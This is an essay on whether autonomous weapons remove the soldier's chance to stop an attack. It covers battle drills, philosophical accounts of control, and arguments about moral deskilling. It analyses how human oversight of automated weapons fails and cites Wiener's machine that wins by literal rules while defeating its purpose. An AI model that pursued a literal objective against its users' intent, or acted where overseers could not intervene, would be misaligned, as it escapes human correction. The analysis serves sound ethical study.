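# Drilled combat behaviour, moral deliberation and autonomous weapons

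## What drill, deliberation and weapon autonomy mean

Armies drill soldiers by making them repeat a response until it comes fast and reliably, without a fresh decision each time. Autonomous weapons can pick out and attack targets on their own once someone has activated them. Writers on killing in war disagree about how the two compare. Some hold that a soldier acting from drill can still stop or change course when something looks wrong, and that an army gives up this possibility when it hands the attack to an autonomous weapon. Others reply that a drilled soldier has very little ability to do this, or that the thinking can happen earlier. Much of the disagreement comes from loose use of "automatic", "decide" and "autonomous".

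Suppose four American infantry soldiers are outside a closed door. They have trained on "Enter and Clear a Room", one of the *Common Battle Drills for all Infantry Units*, an undated set of older U.S. Army task sheets. Enemy fighters are probably in the building, and civilians may be among them. The first soldier goes in and moves left or right, whichever way is clearer, towards one of two corners. The second follows almost at once and goes the opposite way. Each "eliminates all immediate threats" while moving. The third and fourth enter in turn and take up positions, until the team covers the whole room. A man is standing by the far wall with something dark in his hand.

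The drill fixes who enters first, which way each soldier turns and which part of the room each one covers, but a soldier still has to judge whether the man is a "threat", very quickly and while moving. The same sheet tells the soldiers to fire precisely at enemy combatants and to identify non-combatants. The standard for the task includes keeping civilian casualties low and obeying the rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force.

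In high-intensity combat, according to a note to the drill, a soldier may first throw a grenade into the room if the rules of engagement permit it and the walls are strong enough. The leading pair go in right after the explosion, firing aimed bursts at threats in their sectors. Most of the judgment about the man by the wall is then made before anyone has seen him, and the last good chance to spare him comes before the soldiers enter instead of after. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons concerns a similar shift of judgment to an earlier point, over longer distances and times.

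### What battle drills are for

The U.S. Army's *Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2024) describes battle drills as tasks that teach a soldier or a small unit to react and survive in common combat situations. A cue that the soldiers see or hear starts the drill. They then carry it out "instinctively", with little direction from a leader and little or no notice. The manual lists fifteen numbered drills, five of them in separate versions for the platoon and the smaller squad. Some answer things that the enemy does, such as an ambush, shelling or a chemical attack. Others are small attacks in their own right: knocking out a bunker, getting into a trench, breaching mined wire, clearing a room. (That is the January 2024 list. Battle Order's *ATP 3-21.8 Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad*, a page in an online archive of military documents, mentions a version of June 2025.)

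The obvious purpose of drill is speed. *Battle Drills and Crew Drills*, an appendix to an older Army infantry manual, limits drills to situations that need an instantaneous response. The clearest example is the near ambush, in which the enemy opens fire from within hand-grenade range. Soldiers in the kill zone, the ground under that fire, shoot back at once, because stopping to work out what to do would leave them exposed. If there is no cover, they assault straight through the ambush without waiting for an order. If there is cover, they take the nearest and throw smoke.

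Drill also coordinates people who cannot talk to each other. A soldier clearing a room can turn away from half of it only because someone else is certain to be covering that half. Drill is meant to work even when people are afraid, and the U.S. Army lists building teamwork and cohesion under stress as one of its advantages. The idea is that frightened people can still do what they have done many times before, even if they could not work it out on the spot.

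Drills vary widely in how much judgement they leave open, and to whom. The near ambush drill leaves almost none in the first seconds. "Break Contact" starts only after a leader has judged that the enemy is the stronger force and has chosen to get away. In "Knock Out Bunker", the platoon leader goes forward, works out how many enemy weapons there are, looks for a blind side and picks the bunker that poses the greatest threat. Somebody pushes a grenade through the opening only near the end. Under the older appendix, soldiers are to execute drills instinctively, while leaders are to make decisions rapidly and give brief spoken orders. Arguments about "the drilled soldier" tend to blur these differences, but it matters whether the soldier meant is the private in the kill zone or the lieutenant choosing a bunker.

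Parade drill, the marching, turning and handling of arms on command, is easy to confuse with battle drill. It trains soldiers to respond to a commander's voice, whereas battle drill often trains them to respond to the situation without an order. Parade drill was once combat training too. In the late sixteenth century, Maurice of Nassau's system broke the use of a firearm into forty-two movements, and infantry fought in the formations they had practised. Longer-ranged weapons ended that use, and armies now keep parade drill mostly for ceremony and to instil the habit of prompt obedience.

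Marksmanship training teaches one person to hit a target. The U.S. Army organises it around the "shot process", a mental checklist covering the time before, during and after the shot, which lets the firer attend to one task at a time. The Army states in its instructions for a shoulder-fired launcher that soldiers "may interrupt the shot process at any point before the trigger sear disengages", the sear being the catch that holds back the firing mechanism. It applies the same process to every weapon. Soldiers therefore have permission to stop at any point before the shot, but this does not show that a scared soldier three steps into a room can do so.

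Someone other than the person holding the weapon can also stop the firing, so a soldier who hasn't noticed that something is wrong may be stopped by another who has. A machine-gun leader, for example, can interrupt firing by calling out or, when noise drowns out the call, by raising a hand in front of the forehead, palm outward, and bringing it down sharply.

### Automatic action, deliberation and decision

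Automatic action is behaviour that people carry out from training or habit with little attention or conscious choice, such as changing gear in a familiar car. Unlike a reflex such as blinking, it is learned and done for a purpose. The definition does not imply that such an action is unstoppable, and theories of skill disagree about whether people can notice and correct it while doing it.

Deliberation is weighing reasons for and against an act. A decision ends it by settling what to do. Deliberation can take weeks or almost no time. A commander and a legal adviser who spend several days on whether to strike a building are deliberating. A soldier who sees that the dark object in a man's hand is a telephone and holds fire is perhaps deliberating too.

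The "perhaps" is needed because an onlooker cannot easily tell a very fast weighing of reasons from a trained response to the shape of a telephone, and the soldier may not be able to either. The answer also depends on how deliberation is defined. Someone who reserves the word for slow, conscious reasoning will find hardly any of it in a firefight, but it will be everywhere if every sensitive response counts. Either definition can therefore settle the question without any evidence about soldiers.

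For the question about weapons, the label matters less than the power to intervene, meaning a person's ability to halt, change or abandon an action already under way. This power is distinct from deliberation. A soldier can have it without ever using it, and a person can deliberate at length over a letter but be unable to stop it once it is posted. So even if soldiers rarely deliberate in combat, that alone does not show that they cannot stop.

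Saying that a machine "decides", or that the decision "passes to the machine", can also mislead, because it suggests that the soldier's weighing of reasons now happens inside the weapon. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, holds that present and near-future systems are not agents. In his view they execute processes, and he calls the results "action-outputs". If Wood is right, either a person weighs the reasons at some other time or nobody does.

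### Autonomous weapons and the loop

States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons for use in international forums (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The United States has its own definition, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 text. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Wood follows this definition and that of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which refers to autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets.

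This definition is broader than the popular picture of a killer robot. On Wood's reading, it covers weapons without artificial intelligence, even purely mechanical ones, and weapons aimed at equipment rather than people. It also covers weapons that somebody is watching, because a weapon that needs no further human input meets the definition even if an operator is ready to switch it off.

Discussions of human control therefore refer to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and attacking it. With a human **in the loop**, a person takes a direct part in each use of force. For example, the crew of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American remotely piloted aircraft, studies the target from the ground and releases the weapon. With a human **on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. The Phalanx gun on many warships has a mode in which it detects, tracks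 and fires at an incoming missile by itself, though the crew can stop it. With the human **off the loop**, nobody can guide or override the weapon after launch. The Israeli Harpy, in its original form, flies to an area, searches for radar emissions and dives on a radar that no operator has specifically chosen beforehand.

These categories describe how a weapon is used more than what kind of weapon it is. A Phalanx crew that goes back to giving the firing command itself is in the loop again, though the gun is the same. Wood reserves "fully autonomous" for off-the-loop use, while the American definition of autonomous weapons also covers supervised ones, so two people who disagree about "autonomous weapons" may have different machines in mind.

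If we know where people are in the loop, we know who could act but little about how well they would do it. Wood points out that an operator may have to press the button for every shot and still not understand the surroundings or the machine well enough for this to count as control. That worry lies behind the phrase "meaningful human control", which Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 introduced. Its meaning is still disputed. The Department of Defense prefers to ask for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not specify a position in the loop.

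The American terms may change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS wants the definition to treat the "kill chain", the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for a more modest update to the existing categories.

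Practice may also be changing. Bloomberg journalists reviewed an unpublished revision of American targeting doctrine from April 2026, and NDTV published their account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and possible future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms above, that would move the human from in the loop to on it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The two statements do not strictly conflict, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine a possible future, but it is unclear how long the official's assurance will hold.

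### Two losses and four positions

People who fear that autonomous weapons will displace human judgement often conflate two different losses.

A person can lose the power to intervene in a particular attack, or lose the capacity for moral judgement over a career. The first loss happens on a given day to whoever launched the weapon, and it depends on the machine and how people use it: whether there is a communications link, a stop command and enough time to give it. Writers call the second loss moral deskilling, the idea that people who no longer face situations that call for moral judgement slowly lose the ability to judge well.

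Loss of control over a weapon and loss of moral judgement can each occur without the other. A sergeant with twenty years' experience of hard choices may launch a Harpy and be unable to call it back. She has lost control of that attack, but her judgement is intact. An operator who has spent ten years beside a weapon he could have stopped at any moment, but never had cause to, can still intervene but may no longer notice when he should. An abort button would help the sergeant but not the operator, who can already stop his weapon. The relevant evidence also differs. Her case depends on reaction times and communication links, while his depends on what happens to a skill over years without practice.

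There are four main positions in the debate. One is that autonomous weapons remove the chance to stop or change an attack, which even a heavily drilled soldier keeps. Another is that soldiers will lose their moral skill if machines decide for them for long enough, whether or not anyone could have overridden the machines. Some argue against both positions that drilled soldiers have little deliberation left to lose, because training has already made much of their killing automatic. This argument often relies on disputed figures for how many soldiers fired their weapons in past wars. Others, including Wood, argue that people can deliberate before launch by limiting where, when and against what the weapon may act.

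## The case that autonomous weapons remove the soldier's chance to stop

A soldier clearing a room by drill can still hold fire when the dark object in a man's hand turns out to be a telephone. If an army sends a weapon that nobody can call back, nobody can make that correction once the weapon has gone. The case against such weapons on this ground has five steps:

1. Military training joins automatic routines to moments in which the soldier can reflect.
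2. In those moments the soldier can halt the act or change it.
3. This power is part of what makes the act the soldier's own.
4. Some autonomous weapons leave no such moment to anyone.
5. So using those weapons removes something that drill leaves in place.

This is a reconstruction. The steps come from writers with different concerns, and few of them had infantry drill in mind.

*The Decomposition of Autonomy*, a published but undated talk on drones, comes close to this argument. It draws on Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher of technology, who holds that people pick up ways of speaking, thinking and making things before they can reflect on them, and become individuals by modifying them. The talk describes human life as "composing autonomy and the automatic", and warns that states which automate warfare are losing the ability to modify the process. But the loss it describes is a whole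 society's loss of the ability to conduct war as a form of politics. Even if the talk is right about societies, it doesn't follow that an individual soldier can stop himself from firing.

The Army's instruction to identify non-combatants and its permission to break off a shot are better evidence for the argument's opening steps. Elke Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021) gives a psychological version of these steps, taken from a briefing that the computer scientist Noel Sharkey wrote for United Nations talks in 2018. In this version, people first respond to most events with automatic reasoning, which slower deliberative reasoning can override when something is new, difficult or exceptional. The instructions and this general model of the mind show that armies expect soldiers to be able to stop, but laboratory experiments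 are needed to test whether soldiers can do so at speed.

### Frankfurt's coasting driver

The claim that the power to stop makes an act one's own comes from the philosophy of action. In 1963 Donald Davidson argued that a movement is intentional because it is caused by the person's desire for something and belief that the movement will bring it about. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) uses a well-known example to argue that this account leaves out control. A man shoots at a woman he wants to kill and misses, but the noise wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample her to death. His shot led to the death he wanted, but it would be odd to say that he killed her intentionally, because he could not control the pigs.

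Harry Frankfurt offered a different test in "The Problem of Action" (1978). He asked whether the person is guiding the movements as they happen, whatever caused them. His example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with the speed and direction, so he never touches the brake or the wheel. Frankfurt holds that he is still guiding the car, because he was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and able to do so "more or less effectively". As Di Nucci puts it, a person can be in control of something without actively controlling it.

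This account fits drilled action well. A soldier may turn left through a door without thinking about it or deciding to. On Frankfurt's test, the turn is still his action if he was ready and able to change it.

A supervisor might watch an autonomous weapon for two years without ever using her power to abort an attack. On Frankfurt's account, she may still have been guiding every attack, just as the driver guided the car. But she was guiding none of them if her link to the weapon had failed without her noticing, because she was prepared to intervene but unable to, or if she had stopped paying attention, because she was able to intervene but not prepared to. Her record would show no aborts in all three cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to show her an attack that she ought to stop, for instance in an exercise, and see what she does.

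So Frankfurt's account can be used to support either side. Di Nucci (2016), in *Are drones out of control?*, rejects the common assumption that handing critical tasks to a machine means less control overall, and says that this assumption rests on a mistaken idea of control. If control is readiness to intervene, a commander can delegate a great deal and still keep control, as long as the commander is ready and able to intervene.

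There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on guidance. Frankfurt was explaining what separates actions from mere bodily movements, and the car was an illustration. A munition many kilometres away is not part of anyone's body, so extending his account to it takes a further step. *The Guidance Theory of Action*, a critical review from 2021, also finds fault with the later theories that use Frankfurt's idea to explain automatic and habitual action, and turns instead to Elizabeth Anscombe's view of what an action is.

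A more serious difficulty for the guidance account comes from Frankfurt himself. In 1969 he argued that people can be morally responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. Suppose a man decides to commit a murder and carries it out without wavering. Unknown to him, someone was standing by to force him to do it if he wavered. The man had no alternative, but he still seems blameworthy. In another paper Di Nucci argues that this example is incompatible with the guidance account. On that account, an act is mine only if I could have intervened in it, so the murderer, who could not have held back, was not really acting.

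Anyone who wants to use Frankfurt against autonomous weapons must either give up his 1969 example or accept that a soldier can own a killing he had no power to stop. Those who keep the example could drop the claim about ownership and still defend the chance to stop on practical grounds, because it sometimes saves a life. That argument is more modest and easier to test.

### Machines that outrun the people using them

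*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gave the best-known warning about machines that people cannot interfere with. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He argued that people may be able to understand any machine eventually, but may not do so before it has finished acting. He was responding to the assumption that people can always correct the machines they make. He compared the problem to that of a driver whose car may hit a wall before he can react to what he sees and brake.

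Wiener's evidence was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, using tactics nobody had foreseen. He expected learning machines to take over the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win by those rules and sacrifice the nation's survival.

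Wiener concluded that people who use a machine so fast and irrevocable that they cannot interfere with it "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". The warning supports the fourth step above, since it describes a machine that leaves no moment for stopping. It does not quite support a ban, because Wiener allows for somebody who is sure enough of the purpose to start the machine anyway. People who would do the moral thinking before launch can therefore accept his warning as written. But he plainly doubted that anyone would often be that sure. Most of his examples are of wishes granted too literally. In another, the owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

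Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, builds on Wiener but goes further. She thinks that the operator of a weapon that uses artificial intelligence becomes one part of a system of sensors, software and screens, and that the system shapes what operators notice and how fast they have to act. For this reason, she thinks these weapons don't fit the common view of weapons as tools that do what their users want. She claims that such systems gradually take away the room that operators need to act as moral agents.

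Schwarz challenges the idea of meaningful human control. She says it usually requires an operator to make a conscious and informed decision, know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings, be trained, and be able to act in time. The weapon must also be predictable and tested. Schwarz adds conditions from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. To take moral responsibility, people must see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee what may happen, and decide in a way that is their own, free from undue influence. These conditions put much more weight on what the person knows than Frankfurt's driver example does.

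She then gives three sets of limits that make these conditions hard to meet:

- **Cognitive limits.** People working with computers tend to fall back on automatic reasoning. They skip over doubtful or missing evidence, and they defer to the machine.
- **Epistemic limits.** The operator often cannot tell what a recommendation rests on. If a human commander orders a strike that seems unfair to people with darker skin, the operator may know that commander's background and prejudices well enough to challenge it. A bias hidden in training data gives her much less to go on.
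- **Temporal limits.** The weapon may finish before anybody has thought about it. Schwarz cites Phalanx and SeaRAM, ship defences that complete their work in seconds.

Schwarz doubts that people can keep the control that a morally meaningful decision requires, but she still thinks meaningful human control is useful as a legal concept that guarantees some minimum of human involvement.

Schwarz's argument covers more than autonomous weapons as the U.S. Department of Defense defines them. One of her cases is ATLAS, an American programme for ground vehicles that aimed to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than manual methods. The system presents a list of "objects of interest" and a human chooses from it, so the human is in the loop. Her companion paper, *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, mentions a test flight of the MQ-9 Reaper with a pod that let the aircraft find, track and propose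 a target to its operator. If she is right about these cases, leaving the decision to fire with a human does not solve the problem. But the operator in both cases can still decline to fire. Schwarz shows that operators may use this power badly or rarely, whereas the argument that autonomous weapons remove the soldier's chance to stop needs the stronger claim that operators do not have it.

### No channel, no time, no understanding

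An operator can fail to stop a weapon because no signal would reach it, because it would complete its attack before she could intervene, or because she doesn't know that anything is wrong. Writers on human control often treat these as one problem, although they need different remedies.

An operator with no channel to the weapon might see the mistake and still be unable to stop the weapon. This is always true of the original Harpy, and it is true of a weapon with a radio link if the enemy jams the link. American forces use "killboxes", temporary zones in which they may attack targets. *Drones and Global Technicity*, an earlier or sister version of the talk on Stiegler, describes how a commander can open, activate, freeze and close one. Freezing a killbox should hold back aircrews who hear the order, but it cannot stop a munition that has no receiver.

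Even when the link works and the operator may be watching closely, the attack can be over before she can respond. When a Phalanx gun fires at an incoming missile, its crew has only seconds to intervene, and human reaction times limit how much of that time a supervisor can use. A better radio would not help, because the problem is the speed of the attack. The remedies are to slow the weapon down, delay its action, or make it wait for approval, but against a fast missile any of these may mean losing the ship.

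An operator who does not understand the system has no reason to intervene, even with a working link and plenty of time. Schwarz recounts how researchers trained an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Somebody watching it sort pictures of wolves in snow would see only correct answers. The fault would show only when a dog appeared in snow, and an operator who did not know the classifier relied on snow would not be watching for that.

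Wiener used a comparison from medicine to explain why a lack of information can be as disabling as a lack of means. A paralysed patient cannot move his muscles. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Wiener thought that people using fast machines are like the ataxic patient, because they have a switch but find out too late that they should have used it. In his account, people lack understanding because they lack time. But an operator with a slow weapon and ten minutes to spare may still not know that the radar on her screen stands in a hospital car park.

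All three conditions have to hold at once, and designers settle much of this long before a weapon reaches its users. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), written for Congress by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once the military fields a system. It calls for developers to show that a system meets standards for oversight, among other things, before they win a contract. It also proposes a "temporal minimum", which would make semi-autonomous operation the default and fully autonomous attack an exception for particular missions. Some choices remain after fielding, since a Phalanx crew can still choose to give the firing command itself, but a commander cannot add a radio to a munition after launch.

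### Clearing a room and launching a loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose one searches for enemy radars for forty minutes, then finds a radar and dives for twenty seconds before exploding. Suppose also that it comes in on-the-loop and off-the-loop versions. The times are invented, but they let us compare both versions with the soldiers at the door.

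| Moment | Soldier clearing a room | Munition, on the loop | Munition, off the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | The leader can call off the entry or rule out a grenade | The commander can cancel the launch or change the search area | The commander can cancel the launch or change the search area |
| On the way | A soldier can hold back or shout a warning at the door | The operator can recall the munition or send it elsewhere | Nobody can stop it |
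| When a target appears | The soldier can see the telephone and hold fire | The operator can reject the target | Nobody can stop it |
| Just before the attack | The soldier can break off the shot until the trigger releases | The operator can abort the dive if the link works and enough seconds remain | Nobody can stop it |
| After the attack begins | Nobody can stop the bullet, but the soldier can hold the next shot | Nobody can stop the explosion, but the operator can hold back other munitions | Nobody can stop the explosion or any other munition already in the air |

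On paper, the operator of the supervised munition has at least as many chances to stop as the soldier, and far more time. She has up to forty minutes to learn that the search area is a bad one, while he has only a moment, on the move, when somebody may be about to shoot at him. His chances to stop are not all equal either, because stopping in the doorway may block the others and get them killed. The argument is weak against this munition as such. It is stronger if the link fails, if twenty seconds is too short, or if the picture on the screen is too poor to show what is beside the radar.

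When the human is off the loop, nobody can stop the weapon after launch. The commander can still set limits, such as having the munition destroy itself after forty minutes, but only before launch. If an ambulance parks beside the target radar in the thirtieth minute, nobody can call off the strike, even if the commander is watching the ambulance on live video from a drone.

The comparison also changes if the soldiers throw a grenade into the room first, since nobody can call it back once it is thrown. Drill preserves the chance to stop only for some ways of clearing a room, and people who say that autonomous weapons take that chance away are thinking of soldiers with rifles.

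### What is new if nobody can recall a bullet either

A rifle bullet travelling at 900 metres a second crosses a five-metre room in less than six thousandths of a second. Nobody can stop it in that time, yet the soldier who fired it is clearly the one who killed the man it hits. If a killing counted as a soldier's own act only when he could guide the weapon until impact, no killing with a rifle would count. So the objection to autonomous weapons cannot be only that nobody can intervene for some period before impact.

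The important question is whether anyone learns who is about to die while there is still time to spare them. The soldier has seen the man by the wall before he loses the power to stop, and almost nothing can change in the six thousandths of a second that follow. The commander who launches the unsupervised munition loses that power before the weapon has found a particular radar and before anyone knows who will be standing near it. Anything that might have changed her mind can still happen during the next forty minutes, when she can no longer stop the weapon.

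Even this isn't new, since a mortar bomb or an artillery shell can be in the air long enough for a child to run into the street. Leveringhaus, in *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, points out that a landmine could count as an operationally autonomous weapon, because it can blow up whoever steps on it without an operator. He suggests that "killer robots" may differ from mines because they are cognitive systems, which take in information through sensors, analyse it, decide what to do and do it. That difference may matter to other objections, but it does not support this one. A person who buried a mine last year has no more chance to spare the next passer-by than the commander has to spare the people near the radar. The mine is arguably worse, because it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer.

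Anyone who makes this argument therefore has to object to landmines too, as many people already do. They still need to say what autonomous weapons add, and I think the best answer is that these weapons can take over jobs that mines and shells could never do. A mine cannot pick out one armed man in a room full of people. Armies have had to send soldiers to do that, and those soldiers had the chance to stop. A machine that could tell a rifle from a telephone reliably enough might do the job instead, with nobody able to call it off.

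Whether anything is lost then depends on what the weapon replaces. If an unsupervised munition replaces a pilot who would have looked at the radar site before attacking, a chance to stop is lost. If it replaces an artillery barrage on the same hillside, there was little chance to lose, and the munition may well kill fewer bystanders. The Phalanx in its automatic mode does a job that human gunners could hardly do in time. Autonomous weapons therefore remove a chance to stop that drill leaves in place only when they replace certain methods of attack or defence, which is not grounds for condemning them as a class.

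Where a weapon does replace a person, the value of that person's chance to stop is still in question. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, complains that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, feels no harmful emotions and reliably acts on his conclusions. Real soldiers are biased, frightened and tired. Given the pace of progress in sensors and artificial intelligence, Heller expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with the law of war better than human soldiers do. The argument about stopping does not depend on an idealised soldier, only on real ones sometimes noticing a mistake in time, but its strength depends on how often they do. Suppose that in a hundred cases soldiers would wrongly begin five attacks and stop two of them, while a machine that nobody can stop would wrongly attack twice. If each completed attack kills one person,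 the soldiers kill three people by mistake and the machine kills two. Someone who would still rather send the soldiers needs a reason other than the lives saved by stopping, and has to return to the claim that a killing should be somebody's own act.

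## The case that moral skill is lost when machines do the deciding

Suppose again that soldiers would kill three people by mistake where a machine would kill two. There might still be a reason to send the soldiers, because an army needs people who are good at deciding whom to kill, and perhaps they stay good at it only by doing it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes this kind of argument in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). She grants for the sake of argument that machines will one day use force more accurately and fairly than people do, but still sees a serious risk of moral deskilling among soldiers who no longer make the hard decisions.

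### From practice to deskilling

Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that a virtue is a settled trait of character that reliably leads someone to act well, and that nobody is born with one. People become honest by telling the truth again and again, at first by copying someone who is already honest. In time they see for themselves why honesty is good, and they learn whom to tell the truth to, when, and how much of it to tell. Vallor thinks soldiers acquire courage, honour and compassion in the same way.

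She then separates moral skill from virtue. Moral skill is know-how, such as the ability to tell what a situation calls for. Someone can have it and still lack virtue, because he doesn't reliably act on it or acts well only to win promotion. Virtue still requires the skill, though. A lieutenant who sincerely wants to spare civilians will fail if he cannot tell a fleeing family from a retreating squad. Anything that destroys the skill therefore destroys the virtue too.

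Vallor expects automation to take away soldiers' practice in moral judgement. She calls this "deskilling", a word from the sociology of work, where Harry Braverman used it in 1974 for what happened to machinists and other workers when factories automated their tools. If a weapon picks the targets, soldiers have fewer occasions to judge who is a legitimate target and how much force to use. A supervisor can still approve or veto, but that is a much narrower job, especially if one person has a fraction of a second to do it while watching dozens or hundreds of machines. Vallor suspects that such supervisors would have less discretion than air traffic controllers. She also quotes a U.S. Air Force plan for unmanned aircraft, covering 2009 to 2047, on the new skills that leaders would need, and found nothing in it about moral skill.

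The last step in Vallor's argument is that nobody is fit to overrule a decision without having made decisions "of the very same or a similar kind". Becoming fit to do so takes repeated practice, chances to learn from mistakes, and correction from people who already have the expertise. This matters, for example, when software detects an intrusion into a government network and asks a person to approve or reject a counterattack. The first supervisors might be fine, because they learned the job before the software took it over, but their successors would have nowhere to learn it. Vallor describes the supervisor as "on the loop", but most writers would call someone who approves each counterattack "in the loop". If her argument works, it therefore also counts against relying on a human in the loop as a safeguard.

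The argument also applies beyond autonomous weapons. Vallor discusses an algorithm from West Point's Network Science Center that ranks targets in a terrorist network and tends to choose mid-level lieutenants over top commanders. An army could act on the ranking by sending special forces with rifles. The soldiers could still hold fire, but the officers who used to debate whom to target would lose practice at making that judgement.

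The weakest step is the claim that automation removes the practice. Vallor acknowledges that whether a technology deskills people depends on how they use it, which is an empirical question. Computers, for example, freed many office workers from filing and copying and gave them harder work. She offers no measurements of soldiers, so her argument shows how moral deskilling could happen but not how likely it is.

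### Why the skill would matter if machines did better

Vallor compares moral skill to handicraft. Many people would find it sad if nobody could make beautiful things any more, even if machines made plenty of them, and she thinks the loss of moral skill would be far worse. The comparison gives her argument little support, since few people would accept an extra death to preserve a craft like pottery.

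She also has a more practical reason. She sees the ideal of the virtuous soldier as a kind of contract between an army and everyone else. It restrains soldiers in their treatment of civilians, lets enemies recognise each other as professionals, and lets a society take its soldiers back afterwards. She contrasts the parades for American veterans of the Second World War with the indifferent and often hostile reception of Vietnam veterans. Where fighters abandon the ideal altogether, as in Cambodia, Rwanda and Srebrenica, she sees distrust and fear lasting for generations after the fighting ends.

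Some of these benefits would matter less in a war fought mostly by machines, because fewer soldiers would need to be welcomed home. But people would still start such a war, supervise it and suffer from it. Someone would also have to notice when a machine that usually does well meets a situation its designers never imagined. That is probably the best reason to pay for maintaining moral skill, as insurance against such situations.

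Vallor considers several ways to preserve moral skill. Armies could give up automation, which she thinks may be ideal but is unlikely because automation is so useful. They could teach moral judgement to the engineers who program the weapons, but she doubts that engineers can acquire it from ethics textbooks and briefs on the law of war. She also has doubts about war games and simulators, which may lack the moral gravity of real combat. She would prefer armies to automate only where human judgement is "consistently and gravely inadequate", and to leave soldiers plenty of decisions elsewhere. The Phalanx gun would probably pass this test. She would also like systems that point out morally important features of a battlefield to soldiers, or show them how well their past decisions fit the norms of restraint.

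Vallor's policy would allow more people to be killed by mistake. Suppose soldiers kill three people by mistake in every hundred cases and a machine kills two. The soldiers are worse than the machine but hardly gravely inadequate, so the army would keep sending them, and one more person would die in every hundred cases to keep them in practice. The difference would grow if machines kept improving and soldiers didn't. Vallor agrees that civilian deaths must count in any moral assessment but denies that they settle it, and she doesn't say how many extra deaths the practice would justify.

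### Quick expertise and drill

Vallor argues that moral expertise is quick, in reply to the objection that soldiers under fire make snap judgements and so have little moral practice to lose. People who have a virtue can see the right thing to do as circumstances change, without "laborious calculations". A soldier who recognises a telephone and holds fire may be using a skill that took him years to learn. Vallor adds that keeping any military operation from collapsing into chaos takes a great deal of moral skill, even if many commanders lack it.

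This shows that a fast judgement can be skilled, but not that fast judgements in combat usually are, since a badly trained soldier also fires quickly. In *Virtues and Rules in War*, Rebera and Wood (2025) defend the teaching of military virtue but reject as a caricature the idea that a virtuous soldier just sees the answer. They imagine a soldier who has to choose between pressing an attack and rescuing a wounded comrade. If the choice is easy, a well-trained soldier could apply a rule as fast as a virtuous one could see the answer, but when it is hard even a good soldier has to think carefully and will often get it wrong. Quick expertise therefore seems most reliable in the easy cases, which are probably also the easiest to program.

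In a concession that matters a great deal for drill, Vallor accepts that an army can deskill its people without any machine, by encouraging them to use legalistic templates and decision trees instead of moral reasoning. She says automation would greatly worsen a weakness that may already exist.

A battle drill can look much like one branch of a decision tree. A near ambush triggers return fire, and the army trains soldiers for months so that they won't stop to think about it. Vallor's reasoning implies that an army relying heavily on such drills might have deskilled its privates long before it bought an autonomous weapon. The platoon leader who chooses which bunker to attack would get much more practice in judgement than the private who puts the grenade through the opening.

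Drilled behaviour and virtue both come from repetition, so the effect of a drill on moral skill should depend on what soldiers repeat. Suppose one squad practises clearing rooms that contain both armed and unarmed figures, and an instructor corrects every wrong shot. Those soldiers practise telling people apart as well as moving through a door. A second squad that begins every exercise with a grenade gets much less of that practice. If a machine took over room clearing, the first squad would therefore lose more moral practice than the second.

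Military drill poses a problem for Vallor's doubts about simulators. Soldiers drill in mock buildings, against targets or colleagues who are in no real danger. If these exercises can build moral skill, it is hard to see why good simulations could not build some of it in the supervisors of autonomous weapons. If they cannot, soldiers must learn moral skill in combat or bring it from somewhere else. Vallor needs a relevant difference between drill and simulation, and she doesn't give one.

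### What systematic killing does to the people who take part

In Vallor's account, soldiers lose moral skill because they stop using it. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, describe a different process, in which people lose moral agency through their daily work. Renic and Schwarz are answering those who favour autonomous weapons because machines feel no rage or fear. They agree that angry and frightened soldiers commit atrocities, but point out that calm, well-organised people have committed some of the worst in history.

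They worry about "intensified systematization", by which they mean violence organised above all around calculation, classification and efficient elimination. They accept some systems, since armies need organisation and the laws of war are themselves a set of fixed rules. But they think this intense form turns the people under attack into members of a category, so that nobody asks whether a particular person deserves to die, and leaves the attackers with little judgement of their own to exercise.

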